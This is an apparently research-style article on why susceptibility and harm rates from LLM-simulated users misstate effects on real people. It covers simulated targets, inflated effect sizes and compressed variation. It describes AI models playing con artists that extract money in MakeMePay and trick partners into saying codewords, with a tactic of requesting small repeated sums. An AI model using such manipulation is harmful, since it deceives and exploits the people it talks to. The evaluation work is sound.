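# Why absolute susceptibility and harm rates from simulated users fail

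## What a susceptibility or harm rate from simulated users measures

A simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a human user would. AI developers use simulated users to test how a chatbot treats people before real people use it. In tests of persuasion and manipulation, the chatbot argues with the simulated user, and evaluators count how often it succeeds. Other tests measure harm, such as when a conversation leaves a distressed user worse off. The result is usually a percentage. A susceptibility rate is the share of users whose belief or behaviour changes as the persuader intended. A harm rate is the share of users who suffer a defined harm, or of conversations in which a user does.

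The way evaluators produce a susceptibility rate determines whether it should be read as a forecast about people. Readers will tend to read it that way when they see, for example, that a chatbot talked 57% of its targets into paying.

### From a persona to a percentage

The evaluator first writes a persona, a description of the person that the simulated user has to act out. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method of giving a language model some background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, showing it the experimental material, and asking how this type of person would respond. A richer persona draws on one real person's earlier survey answers and interview transcripts, which makes the simulated user a "digital twin" of that person.

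Next, the system under test and the simulated user hold a conversation, normally with a limit on the number of turns. The evaluator then needs an outcome for each conversation. One option is to ask the simulated user the same question before and after the conversation, such as how strongly it agrees with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. Another is to have a second language model, called a judge model, label the transcript, for example as manipulative or harmful. If the aim is to get the simulated user to do something, such as hand over money, a simple rule can check whether it did.

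To turn scores on a scale into a percentage, the evaluator needs a cutoff, the point at which a user counts as persuaded or harmed. A simulated user who moves from 40 to 43 counts as persuaded if any movement is enough, but not if the cutoff is ten points. The evaluator then reports the percentage of users who meet the cutoff.

### Persuasion tests with simulated targets

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the language model GPT-4.5, provides an example. In a game called MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the target. OpenAI had an older model, GPT-4o, play the target and told it that it had just received $100 and should use the money rationally. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, more than any other model in the comparison.

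OpenAI also measured the share of the available money that each system extracted. Deep research, OpenAI's research agent, ranked first with 21%, ahead of GPT-4.5, which had led in how often it got a payment. GPT-4.5 had settled on asking for two or three dollars at a time, which often worked but raised little. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on whether one counts payments or money, and counting only payments of at least $20 would probably have cut GPT-4.5's 57% success rate to a fraction of that.

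The same report includes MakeMeSay, in which the tested model tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword. The tested model wins if the partner says the word first and afterwards cannot guess that it was the codeword. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o, and deep research won 24%. OpenAI describes the partner as a model "simulating a human", but the score counts how often GPT-4o says a word such as "crate".

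Academic benchmarks follow the same pattern. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. Seven of these tests need a simulated target, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, played that role in all seven. In one of them, False Claim, the tested model writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question. The simulated target reads the paragraph and answers the question, and the success rate is the share of its responses that give that wrong answer.

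The denominator of that rate includes paragraphs that don't argue for the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, and each of those counts as an attempt at persuasion that will usually fail. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A low rate on such a test can therefore mean that a model is bad at persuading people or that it is unwilling to argue for the falsehood.

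OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 report that it was reconsidering its approach, since real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a single short game leaves out. Other evaluators still use both games. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applies them to newer persuaders, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with 100 games for each pair of persuader and target. UK Government BEIS's *Make Me Pay*, a version of one of the games for the open-source testing framework Inspect, was updated in February 2026.

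The Inspect version comes with three marks. The default mark is cautious and rational about money. The "guarded" mark is warned that the other party will try to deceive it and told to give nothing away for any reason. The "generous" mark aims to give the money away as soon as possible. The same con artist would probably have a success rate near zero against the guarded mark and a very high one against the generous mark. None of the three is a sample of the public, so the percentage depends heavily on how someone chose to write the mark's prompt.

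### Levels, comparisons and effect sizes

A level is an absolute quantity, such as "30% of users were persuaded". A comparison relates two conditions or systems, as in "system A persuaded more users than system B". Many persuasion experiments aim at comparisons, but a safety decision often needs a level. The decision threshold is the measured level at which a developer or regulator acts, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. It applies to the whole system, unlike the cutoff, which is used to classify individual users. For example, an evaluator might count a user as persuaded after a shift of ten points (the cutoff), and a developer might hold back any system that persuades more than 5% of users (the decision threshold).

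Evaluators can avoid a cutoff by reporting the average change in opinion. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they agreed with a claim on a 0–100 scale, let a language model argue the other side, and asked again. They measured persuasion as the change in points, counting movement toward the persuader's side as positive. People's answers drift a little when they answer twice, so a control group discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, to measure how much of the change was drift.

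The average shift in points doesn't show how many participants moved, which a rate does. Moore and colleagues found that their participants fell into two clusters of similar size, one that barely moved and one that shifted about eleven times as far. But a rate can also make a modest difference look large. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025) counted a dialogue as a success if the participant's opinion moved at all in the intended direction. By that cutoff, the most persuasive model succeeded in 63.1% of dialogues and the least persuasive in 41.1%, although their mean shifts were 2.36 and 1.83 points.

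Researchers comparing experiments with different scales usually convert points into an effect size, most often Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses it to compare simulated experiments with human ones. An effect size depends on how varied the respondents are as well as on how strongly they react. If a message raises agreement by 8 points over the control group and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points, d is 0.4. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same 8-point rise gives a d of 0.8.

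### The rate as a weighted sum

Real users differ, and any rate averages over them. Divide the users into groups, write w for a group's share of all users and p for the probability of the outcome in that group. The true rate is then

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A simulated test has to get the p's right, so the simulated users must respond as real ones do. It also has to get the w's right, so the personas must occur in the same proportions as in the real user base. The labels must be right too, because a judge model that misses real cases or wrongly flags others changes the count even when the simulated conversations match real ones.

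Some invented figures show how much each error can matter. Suppose 80% of users are cautious and 20% are trusting. Chatbot A persuades 5% of the cautious users and 40% of the trusting ones, so its true rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Chatbot B is half as persuasive in each group, so its true rate is 6%. Now suppose the evaluator makes three mistakes. First, half of the personas are trusting instead of 20%. Second, chatbots persuade cautious simulated users three times as often as real cautious users, and trusting ones one and a half times as often as real trusting users. Third, the judge model misses 10% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of clean conversations.

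| What the evaluator gets wrong | Reported rate for A | Reported rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 6% |
| The mix of users | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| The responses | 24% | 12% |
| The labels | 19.6% | 14.8% |
| All three | 40% | 25% |

Any one mistake is enough to make the absolute rate wrong. Errors in opposite directions might cancel, but you couldn't tell from the rate alone. The comparison between A and B is more reliable. A leads B in every row, and remains twice as persuasive when the mix or the responses are wrong. The gap in percentage points is less reliable, growing from 6 to 15 when all three mistakes occur together.

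A keeps its lead here because both chatbots are tested with the same inaccurate simulated users and the same inaccurate judge, and we assume the errors affect both chatbots equally. But if simulated users fall for flattery more readily than people do, a flattering chatbot will rank higher than it should.

The evidence is mixed on whether model rankings hold when the simulated user changes. Dementaviciute and colleagues reran two of their tests with a Claude model as the simulated target, and the new rankings of the fifteen models correlated fairly well with the old ones, at 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 would be the same order. But in a test about eating less meat, the rankings from the persona written as easy to persuade and the persona written as hard to persuade did not agree at all (a correlation of −0.30). With only 40 conversations per model and persona, chance may account for part of this.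 Moore and colleagues likewise found that the choice of simulator changed the ranking of leading models as persuaders. Changing the task affects rankings even more. Seven different models came first across the nine tests, and the average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was 0.25.

Labels have been checked less. Three tests in that study use a judge model, but only one came with human verdicts for comparison. On that test, the judge's labels matched the human verdicts in 77% of 211 cases.

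### A rate measured on people

Rates from human participants also depend on choices, though fewer of them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option reasoning questions and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, and after each discussion they answered again and learned the correct answer. The assistant was GPT-4.5, the model that scored 57% in MakeMePay, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For some students, it argued for the wrong answer in all the first four conversations.

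By the fourth conversation, those students were wary and adopted the assistant's answer 35% of the time when it disagreed with them. In the fifth, the figure rose to 61%, although the assistant had not improved. The students felt sure about the first four questions but unsure about the fifth, which Jones and colleagues think likely explains the rise.

They also calculated how often a student would have switched by chance. For a student with confidence c, between 0 and 1, that chance is (1 − c)/2, which falls from 50% for someone with no idea to zero for someone who is certain. This baseline averaged 40% on the final question, so the 61% is about 21 points above chance. The students' confidence moved 19 points towards the assistant's answer. In conditions without feedback, people went along with a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time.

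In terms of the weighted sum, the responses here are real and the labels are simple, because each student either chose the assistant's answer or did not. The mix remains an open question, because psychology undergraduates with an average age of about 22 are a narrow group of chatbot users and the questions were unusual.

Real people have also played MakeMePay. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 participants to that scenario, a charity appeal or a hotel booking, after either a video on the history of AI or a tutorial on how language models learn. In their statistical model, the odds of paying the con artist were about 0.15 times the odds of giving to the charity. Participants who did pay after watching the video gave $60.82 on average, whereas GPT-4.5 requested only two or three dollars from GPT-4o. The study used a different persuader model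 with different instructions, so its results can't be used to convert OpenAI's 57% into a human rate, but they do suggest that people and simulated targets give money differently.

### Why developers simulate

Cost is a large part of why researchers use simulated users, even if human participants give better numbers. Fan and colleagues recruited 313 people at $12 an hour and got 274 usable results. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran seven tests with simulated targets, totaling roughly 32,000 attempts across fifteen models. Most research groups could not afford to hire people for that many conversations.

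Speed matters just as much to a developer. OpenAI ran automated evaluations throughout GPT-4.5's training, on early versions and the finished model. A panel of human participants could hardly keep up with that schedule.

Exposing real people to manipulation also raises ethical problems. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues risked no more than a wrong answer about physics or probability, but the experiments still required approval from an ethics board, consent to some deception and a full debriefing with the correct answers. It is hard to imagine a board approving a study in which a capable con artist goes after people's actual savings, or a chatbot encourages a vulnerable person's delusions to see how often it works. For the most serious harms, simulation may be the only test available before release.

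Simulation is therefore convenient, and sometimes unavoidable, but that doesn't make its percentages accurate for real people. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) writes that human sceptics would have been ideal for his persuasion experiments, but he lacked the time and resources. He used language models instead, which he "presumed to approximate human belief distributions" because they learn from human writing. Experiments that gave the same material to people and to models have tested that presumption and found that simulated people tend to overreact.

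## How much simulated people exaggerate the effect of a message

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) reran dozens of published psychology experiments with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in place of people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) summarises the results. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (differences between experimental conditions) and 46% to 63% of the interactions (where the size of an effect depends on another factor). It also often produced larger effects than people had, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original experiments had none.

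Published results are imperfect for comparison, though, because a published effect may be too large or not real, and it may have been described in the model's training data. Running the same experiment on people and on simulated people at least gives a new human result to compare with.

### The same experiments on people and their simulations

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 US adults. Each person spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and views. They then filled in a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.

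In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 simulates every participant five times, each time from different information. One prompt contains only the participant's age, gender, race, ideology and party, and another contains a paragraph the participant wrote about themselves. The other three contain the participant's survey answers, the interview transcript, or both. The model's task is always to predict how the participant answered. In the experiments, the model receives the same version of the material as the participant did.

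Every simulated person has a real counterpart, so the mix of users (the w's in the weighted sum) is correct. Any systematic gap between the two sets of results therefore comes from how simulated people respond (the p's).

Richer prompts make the simulations more accurate. The demographic simulations matched a person's own GSS answers 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 59.3% from giving everyone the most common answer. Using both survey answers and the interview in the prompt raised this to 72.8%.

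The five experiments came from published studies. Each changed a few sentences of text or instructions and measured how responses differed:

- **Medication:** Participants read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medication, either on purpose or by accident. They then chose what to do next, and the outcome was whether they chose a task about blame and punishment.
- **Bonus:** Participants predicted how upset they would be about missing a bonus after a coin flip, compared with after another person's decision.
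- **Peacemaking:** Participants recalled a conflict between friends in which they had either stepped in or stayed out, and rated how beneficial it was to step in.
- **Stranger:** Participants said whether they would harm a stranger for money. The text called the stranger just "a man" or gave his name, age and character.
- **Typist:** Participants imagined selling typing services from a strong or a weak bargaining position, and decided whether to offer a free sample.

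The table gives Cohen's d for each experiment. The inflation ratio is the effect size among simulated people divided by the effect size among real people in the same experiment, and the bottom row gives the median ratio.

| Experiment | People | Demographics | Self-description | Survey | Interview | Survey and interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.41 | 2.52 | 1.51 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
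| Bonus | 0.37 | 5.61 | 3.67 | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.71 |
| Peacemaking | 0.90 | 7.38 | 6.87 | 5.55 | 4.70 | 5.18 |
| Stranger | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Typist | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.91 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Median inflation ratio | 1 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The error varied more across experiments than the median of 4.9 suggests. With survey and interview data, the ratio was about 2 in the medication experiment and over 7 in the bonus experiment. There were only five experiments, so each median is the ratio from a single one. The 4.9 comes from the typist experiment and the 8.2 from the peacemaking experiment.

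Adding the survey and interview to the prompt removed about 46% of the excess (95% confidence interval 27% to 73%), but even the best prompt exaggerated effects about fivefold. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so they have an interest in the richer prompts doing well, though not in finding that this much exaggeration remains.

Park and colleagues also found that no type of simulation reliably came within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect in any experiment. They calculated that detecting the real typist effect takes 145 people per condition, but a researcher who trusted the interview simulations would recruit only 7. A human study that small would usually miss the effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that people don't react at all.

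### Two ways to inflate an effect size

Cohen's d can grow because the difference between the group means, D, gets bigger or because the standard deviation within the groups, s, gets smaller. Since d = D/s, the inflation ratio is

d(sim)/d(human) = [D(sim)/D(human)] × [s(human)/s(sim)]

The first factor is how much simulated people exaggerate the difference between conditions. The second is how much more people vary than their simulations do. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets us assign a share of the inflation to each factor:

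log(inflation) = log[D(sim)/D(human)] + log[s(human)/s(sim)]

In the earlier example, a message moves real people by 8 points, with a d of 0.4. Suppose it moves simulated people by 20 points and their standard deviation is 10 instead of 20, so d is 2. The inflation ratio is then 5, because the larger difference multiplies d by 2.5 and the smaller spread multiplies it by 2. On the log scale, the smaller spread accounts for 0.69 of the total 1.61, or 43%.

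Park and colleagues did this calculation for the four experiments in which people clearly reacted. Smaller spread accounted for 36% to 38% of the inflation in the simulations built from surveys, interviews or both, 40% in those built from self-descriptions, and 54% in those built from demographics. The rest came from larger differences between conditions.

These shares can be turned back into rough factors. Averaged on the log scale over those four experiments, the effect sizes in the table are inflated about 4.5 times with survey and interview data and about 16 times with demographics alone. (The second figure is so far above the median of 8.2 because of the typist experiment.) Splitting both by the shares gives:

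| Information in the prompt | Factor from smaller spread | Factor from larger difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 4.5 | 3.6 | 16 |
| Survey and interview | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

The richer prompt mostly corrected the spread, but the difference between conditions was still more than twice as large as among people. Evaluators who report average shifts in points instead of effect sizes avoid the error from the spread but not the error in the difference, which was the larger of the two once the prompt contained detailed information.

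### How d reached 32

In the typist experiment, all 513 demographic simulations in one condition chose the answer that the experiment counted, compared with 1 of 539 in the other. The difference is 99.8 percentage points.

Every simulated person in the first group gave the same answer, and only one in the second group differed from the rest of that group. The pooled standard deviation is therefore only about 0.031, which makes d about 32 (0.998 divided by 0.031). If that one person had answered like the rest of the group, the standard deviation would have been zero and d undefined.

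The d of 32 for simulated people is about a hundred times the d of 0.33 for real people, but only part of that difference comes from a stronger reaction. For a yes-or-no answer, the standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, so a d of 0.33 corresponds to a gap of at most about 17 percentage points. The demographic simulations exaggerated that gap at least sixfold, and the rest of the difference in d arose because their answers varied so little.

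For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can instead use Cohen's h, which compares two proportions and cannot exceed about 3.14. On this measure, the typist effect was 0.33 among people, 3.06 in simulations built from demographics and 1.41 in those built from surveys and interviews. Using h for the two yes-or-no experiments and leaving out the stranger experiment gives a median inflation of 8.7 times for demographics and 5.0 times for survey and interview data, so dividing by a very small number does not explain the exaggeration.

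If the two groups' percentages lie evenly on either side of 50%, a Cohen's h of 0.33 is a gap of 16 percentage points and an h of 1.41 is a gap of 65 points. A message that changes about one answer in six among people would therefore appear to change about two in three among simulated people, even when every prompt includes a two-hour interview.

### Reactions that people do not have

In the stranger experiment, real participants were about equally willing to harm the man whether or not the description gave personal details about him (d = 0.04, p = 0.52). Simulations built from demographics or self-descriptions were significantly more willing to harm him when the description gave no personal details, while those built from survey answers were significantly less willing. Only the simulations with an interview in the prompt, like the real participants, showed no significant effect.

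If the material had been a manipulative message, one evaluator would have reported that it works and another that it backfires, even though both used the same model and the same 1,052 people. When the true effect is near zero, an inflation ratio is of little use because any small error in the simulation makes it huge or negative. This result also comes from only one experiment. Park and colleagues chose experiments whose effects 1,000 people should be enough to detect, so those experiments provide little evidence of how simulations handle very weak effects.

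The simulations also showed differences between groups that didn't appear among real participants. In each of the five experiments, Park and colleagues made six comparisons of how strongly two groups reacted, such as liberals and conservatives or men and women. Among real participants, 2 of the 30 comparisons showed a clear difference, and about 1.5 would be expected by chance. The demographic simulations showed 12, none of which appeared among people. Simulations that used survey and interview data did little better, as 11 of their 12 differences were absent among people. Some of these differences may be real but too small for the human sample to detect. Still, an evaluator who used these simulations to find which users are most vulnerable to a chatbot could easily single out the wrong groups.

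Unlike these five experiments, *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested persuasion, using messages that promoted environmentally friendly behaviour. The study had 3,600 participants in three equal groups. The first group consisted of real American adults, and the second of simulated participants based on those adults' traits. The third was fully synthetic, with profiles that a program assembled from lists of names, jobs, education levels, hobbies and views on climate change.

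Participants in each group either read a fixed text, talked to a standard chatbot, or talked to one that adapted to them. The messages asked them to picture their future selves, appealed to their morals, suggested concrete actions, or used an approach picked by a language model. Each chat lasted at most five rounds, according to the study's preprint, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025).

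The real participants' attitudes barely shifted, while both the simulated and the synthetic participants changed their stance significantly. Doudkin and colleagues call this contrast the "synthetic persuasion paradox". The simulated participants came closer to the human result than the synthetic ones, but their shift was still too large.

The synthetic group's error could have come from its mix of people, because the program balanced the profiles across supporters, neutrals and opponents of climate action, and the public may not divide that way. The mix can't explain the error in the simulated group, whose traits came from the real participants. As in Park and colleagues' experiments, the responses were wrong even with the right mix of people.

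Doudkin and colleagues also found that the artificial groups overestimated the size of the effects. This is stronger evidence than statistical significance alone, since a small shift is easier to detect among uniform respondents than among varied ones. Before recruiting anyone, they had tried out persuasion strategies on 15,000 synthetic people, and they then tested a selection on the three groups. A developer that screened for dangerous messages this way would direct its safeguards at messages that hardly affect anyone.

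### Some models exaggerate less

A more capable model can exaggerate effects more. Park and colleagues first ran their study with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's GSS answers 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often, but its median inflation ratio with interviews in the prompt was 5.2, compared with 3.3 for GPT-4o. In the peacemaking experiment, d was 0.90 among people, 2.99 with GPT-4o and 4.70 with Opus 5.5.

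The ranking reversed in the typist experiment (2.97 with GPT-4o and 1.73 with Opus 5.5). We also can't attribute the whole change to the model, because the prompts differed. The GPT-4o prompt added notes written from the viewpoint of experts such as psychologists and told the model to reason through each answer option, while the Opus prompt did neither.

Hoq and Weninger kept the prompt the same and changed only the model. In their human data, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw a label from an AI system, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". Three models then rated the same headlines while simulating the same people. The prompts gave each person's political affiliation and, where available, facts such as age and education.

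Partial eta squared measures the effect of the labels as roughly the share of the variation in ratings that they explain once other factors are set aside. It was about 0.003 for people and 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The labels had less effect on Google's Gemma 2, a mid-sized open model, than on people, at 0.001. For Meta's Llama 3.2, which has only 3 billion parameters, the figure was 0.168.

That last figure is 56 times the human one, but the share of variation grows with the square of the effect. Converted to Cohen's d with the usual formula for two equal groups, the values are roughly 0.11 for people, 0.09 for GPT-5.2, 0.06 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama. Llama's effect is therefore about 8 times the human one, close to the median inflation ratio that Park and colleagues found with demographic prompts.

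Some labels push ratings up and others push them down, so an average over all labels could hide errors. Hoq and Weninger therefore also compared the changes for 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. GPT-5.2 was again closest to people. It also reproduced most of the political bias in the ratings. People rated headlines that suited their own side about 0.50 points higher than headlines that suited the other side, and GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 0.43. Llama showed almost no gap, even though it reacted strongly to the labels.

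So simulated people don't always overreact, even when the prompt contains little more than demographics. But reading a label next to a headline is much simpler than talking with a persuader, and we can't tell from GPT-5.2's good result how it would behave as the target of a con artist. A developer would need human data on the task being simulated to know whether its simulator behaves more like GPT-5.2 or Llama did in this experiment.

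### The starting level is wrong too

Simulated people can also give the wrong answers before anyone tries to influence them. For each GSS question, Park and colleagues measured the gap between the simulated people's average answer and the real participants' average, in standard deviations of the real participants' answers. Ignoring direction, the typical gap was 0.31 for simulations built from demographics and 0.34 for those built from self-descriptions. It was 0.20 for those built from either the survey or the interview, and 0.16 for those built from both.

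For comparison, Park and colleagues used the public results of the 2022 GSS, which a different sample of Americans had answered two years earlier. On the questions the surveys shared, the 2022 averages were off by 0.15 standard deviations. Interviewing each person for two hours therefore gave averages about as accurate as those from a two-year-old public survey.

A gap this large is enough to change a rate. Suppose agreement with a false claim is normally distributed on a 0–100 scale, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. About 31% of people are then above 50. If simulated people start 0.31 standard deviations higher, at a mean of 46.2, about 42% of them are. An evaluator who counts everyone above 50 after a conversation as deceived would overstate the rate by 11 points even if the chatbot had no effect. Asking the question before and after the conversation, and counting only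 the change, removes much of this error.

The errors produced little political slant, with demographic simulations leaning only 0.03 standard deviations towards liberal answers on questions related to ideology. The simulations also differed from people in trust, which is more relevant to persuasion tests. On an index from −1 to 1 of whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, the real participants scored −0.16, the demographic simulations −0.02 and those built from survey answers +0.12. The interview simulations were more distrustful than people, at −0.24. If stated trust carries over into behaviour, some simulated targets may start out too willing to believe a stranger, and others not willing enough.

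For each of five economic games, Park and colleagues worked out which choice would have earned a player the most against the real participants. They then measured how much closer the simulated average was to that choice than the human average, counting zero if it was no closer. The excess averaged 0.042 of the money at stake for demographic simulations and 0.043 for survey and interview simulations, so richer prompts made no difference. Park and colleagues call this pattern hyper-rationality, though some of it could be noise, since by the same measure people's own choices two weeks later exceeded their first ones by 0.013.

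The label fits some games much better than others. Most of the excess comes from the public goods game. In this game, four players each receive $4 and can put money into a common pot that is doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar they put in. People contributed 74% of their money, while simulated people contributed 56%.

In the trust game, a player can send money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Real partners returned enough that sending everything was the most profitable choice. Simulated people sent 52% to 54% of their money, while real people sent 68%, so the simulated people were less rational by this standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player always pays more, 98% of the demographic simulations cooperated, compared with 64% of real people. Using survey and interview data lowered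 the simulated rate to 70%.

The model's default behavior explains these choices better than rationality does. Park and colleagues also ran the model with no information about any person. It sent half the money in the trust game, contributed half in the public goods game and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, which is close to what the demographic simulations did. The simulated target in a test such as MakeMePay also decides what to do with money, so how often it pays could depend as much on the model's defaults as on the con artist's skill.

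### Tested and untested causes

How much simulated people overreact depends on how much information the prompt contains about each person, which model is used, and how that model was trained. When Park and colleagues added more information about each person to the prompt, the median inflation fell from 8.2 to 4.9. When Hoq and Weninger changed the model but kept the prompt, the effect of the labels went from below the human level to far above it. The median inflation disappeared when Park and colleagues used a model they had fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same experiments.

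The split between spread and difference shows how much each part of the formula contributes to the inflation, but it doesn't explain why simulated people agree with one another or why the two conditions differ so much.

Several explanations are plausible but untested. One is that the model has memorized the published findings. All five of Park and colleagues' experiments appeared in journals between 2015 and 2017, so they may well have been in Opus 5.5's training data. In the stranger experiment, the demographic simulations reproduced the published effect, which the real participants did not show. But the survey simulations showed the opposite effect, so memorization can't fully explain the results.

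Differences in attention may also explain the exaggeration. A participant in an online study may skim a paragraph and forget half of it, whereas a language model processes every word. When a prompt contains five demographic facts and one short scenario, the scenario is also most of the information the model has. That would explain why adding a long interview to the prompt weakens the reaction, though the interview could equally help by making the simulated people more varied.

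In persuasion tests, language models may also be unusually receptive to text written by language models. In Doudkin and colleagues' chat conditions, a model wrote the messages and a model played the people who read them. To test this, researchers would need to give simulated and real people messages of similar quality, some written by humans and some by models, and compare how far each kind moved each group.

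The explanation that best fits the typist result is that the model gives the most likely answer for each person. If 58% of people with a certain profile would offer a free sample in one condition and 42% in the other, the model's best guess for each of them is "yes" in the first condition and "no" in the second. If it makes that guess for everyone, the gap grows from 16 percentage points to 100 and the spread within each group disappears, so both parts of the formula would be wrong for the same reason.

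Some indirect evidence supports this. When Park and colleagues asked the model for the probability of each GSS answer for a given person, instead of a single answer, the probabilities were well calibrated: answers rated at 60% were right about 60% of the time. The probabilities therefore capture uncertainty that a single answer leaves out. Asking for probabilities in the experiments too, and comparing their averages between the two conditions, would show how much of the exaggerated difference comes from forcing the model to choose one answer.

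## Too little variation between simulated people

When a model gives its best guess for each person, simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. Researchers call this compressed variation. They often measure it with the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by the standard deviation of human answers to the same question. A ratio of 0.5 means simulated people vary half as much as real people.

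Low variation between simulated people accounted for between a third and just over half of the inflated effect sizes in the experiments by Park and colleagues. It can also distort a susceptibility rate, even though the rate isn't divided by a standard deviation. The rate is the share of people whose reactions pass a cutoff, and that share depends on how widely reactions vary.

### How much variation is missing

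Park and colleagues calculated spread ratios for the simulations they built with Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the median ratio for GSS questions with ordered answers, for personality questions and for the five economic games.

| Information in the prompt | Survey questions | Personality questions | Economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Self-description | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
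| Survey | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Interview | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Survey and interview | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

When the real participants answered again two weeks later, their ratios were 1.00, 1.00 and 1.05, so ordinary fluctuation can't explain the shortfall. The simulated people's ratios are lowest in the games, where even the best prompts produced only about half of the human variation. The games are also the closest of the three to a test such as MakeMePay.

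Without personas, the model's answers hardly vary. When Park and colleagues ran it 200 times with no information about any person, all 200 answers were identical on 83% of the GSS questions. Differences between simulated people therefore have to come from the personas, and a short persona may not produce them. For example, when asked how happy the person was, the simulations based on demographics gave the same answer for all 1,052 participants.

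Other research finds similar or worse compression. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) tested simulated consumers on marketing material. The spread ratio was below 1 in all twelve comparisons, and below 0.50 whenever the model had no empirical evidence, even though the personas differed demographically. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports median ratios of 0.49, 0.63 and 0.58 in three datasets. Those medians exclude questions on which every simulated person gave the same answer (28 in the first dataset), so they slightly understate the problem.

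Simulated people also vary too little in research on persuasion. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared simulated political personas with human data. The personas reproduced the broad differences between parties but varied too little within each group. In a separate part of the study, simulated people with different personalities held 1,080 conversations, and their beliefs shifted more than those of people in comparable research. A simulated persuasion test can easily understate how much people differ and also overstate how much their beliefs shift.

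### Variation within a profile

An overall spread ratio can hide where the variation comes from. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between profiles + variance within profiles

The variance between profiles reflects how much the average answer differs between kinds of people, such as young city dwellers and retired farmers. The variance within profiles reflects how much people of the same kind disagree.

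*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured both parts using 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed one respondent's country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 answers about personal values. Two small models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 questions as that person on topics such as trust, immigration and climate change. A regression predicted the answers from the persona, and the variance it left unexplained was counted as variance within profiles.

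The table sets the human variance at 1. The last column is the square root of the total, which is roughly the spread ratio.

| | Between profiles | Within profiles | Total | Approximate spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.78 |

Gemini's spread ratio of 0.93 looks almost human, but most of the variation is in the wrong place. The differences between profiles are about three times too large, and the variance within profiles is less than a third of what it should be. (The regression adds up the contributions of separate traits, so some of the variance it assigns to individuals may really come from combinations of traits.)

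Variation within profiles matters a great deal in a persuasion test. Some people whose profiles describe them as wary will still fall for a particular scam, perhaps because it reminds them of something in their own lives. A simulation with too little of this variation will make nearly all wary people resist and may make nearly all trusting people give in. An evaluator would then wrongly conclude that only a few easily recognised groups are vulnerable.

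### Typical answers and thin personas

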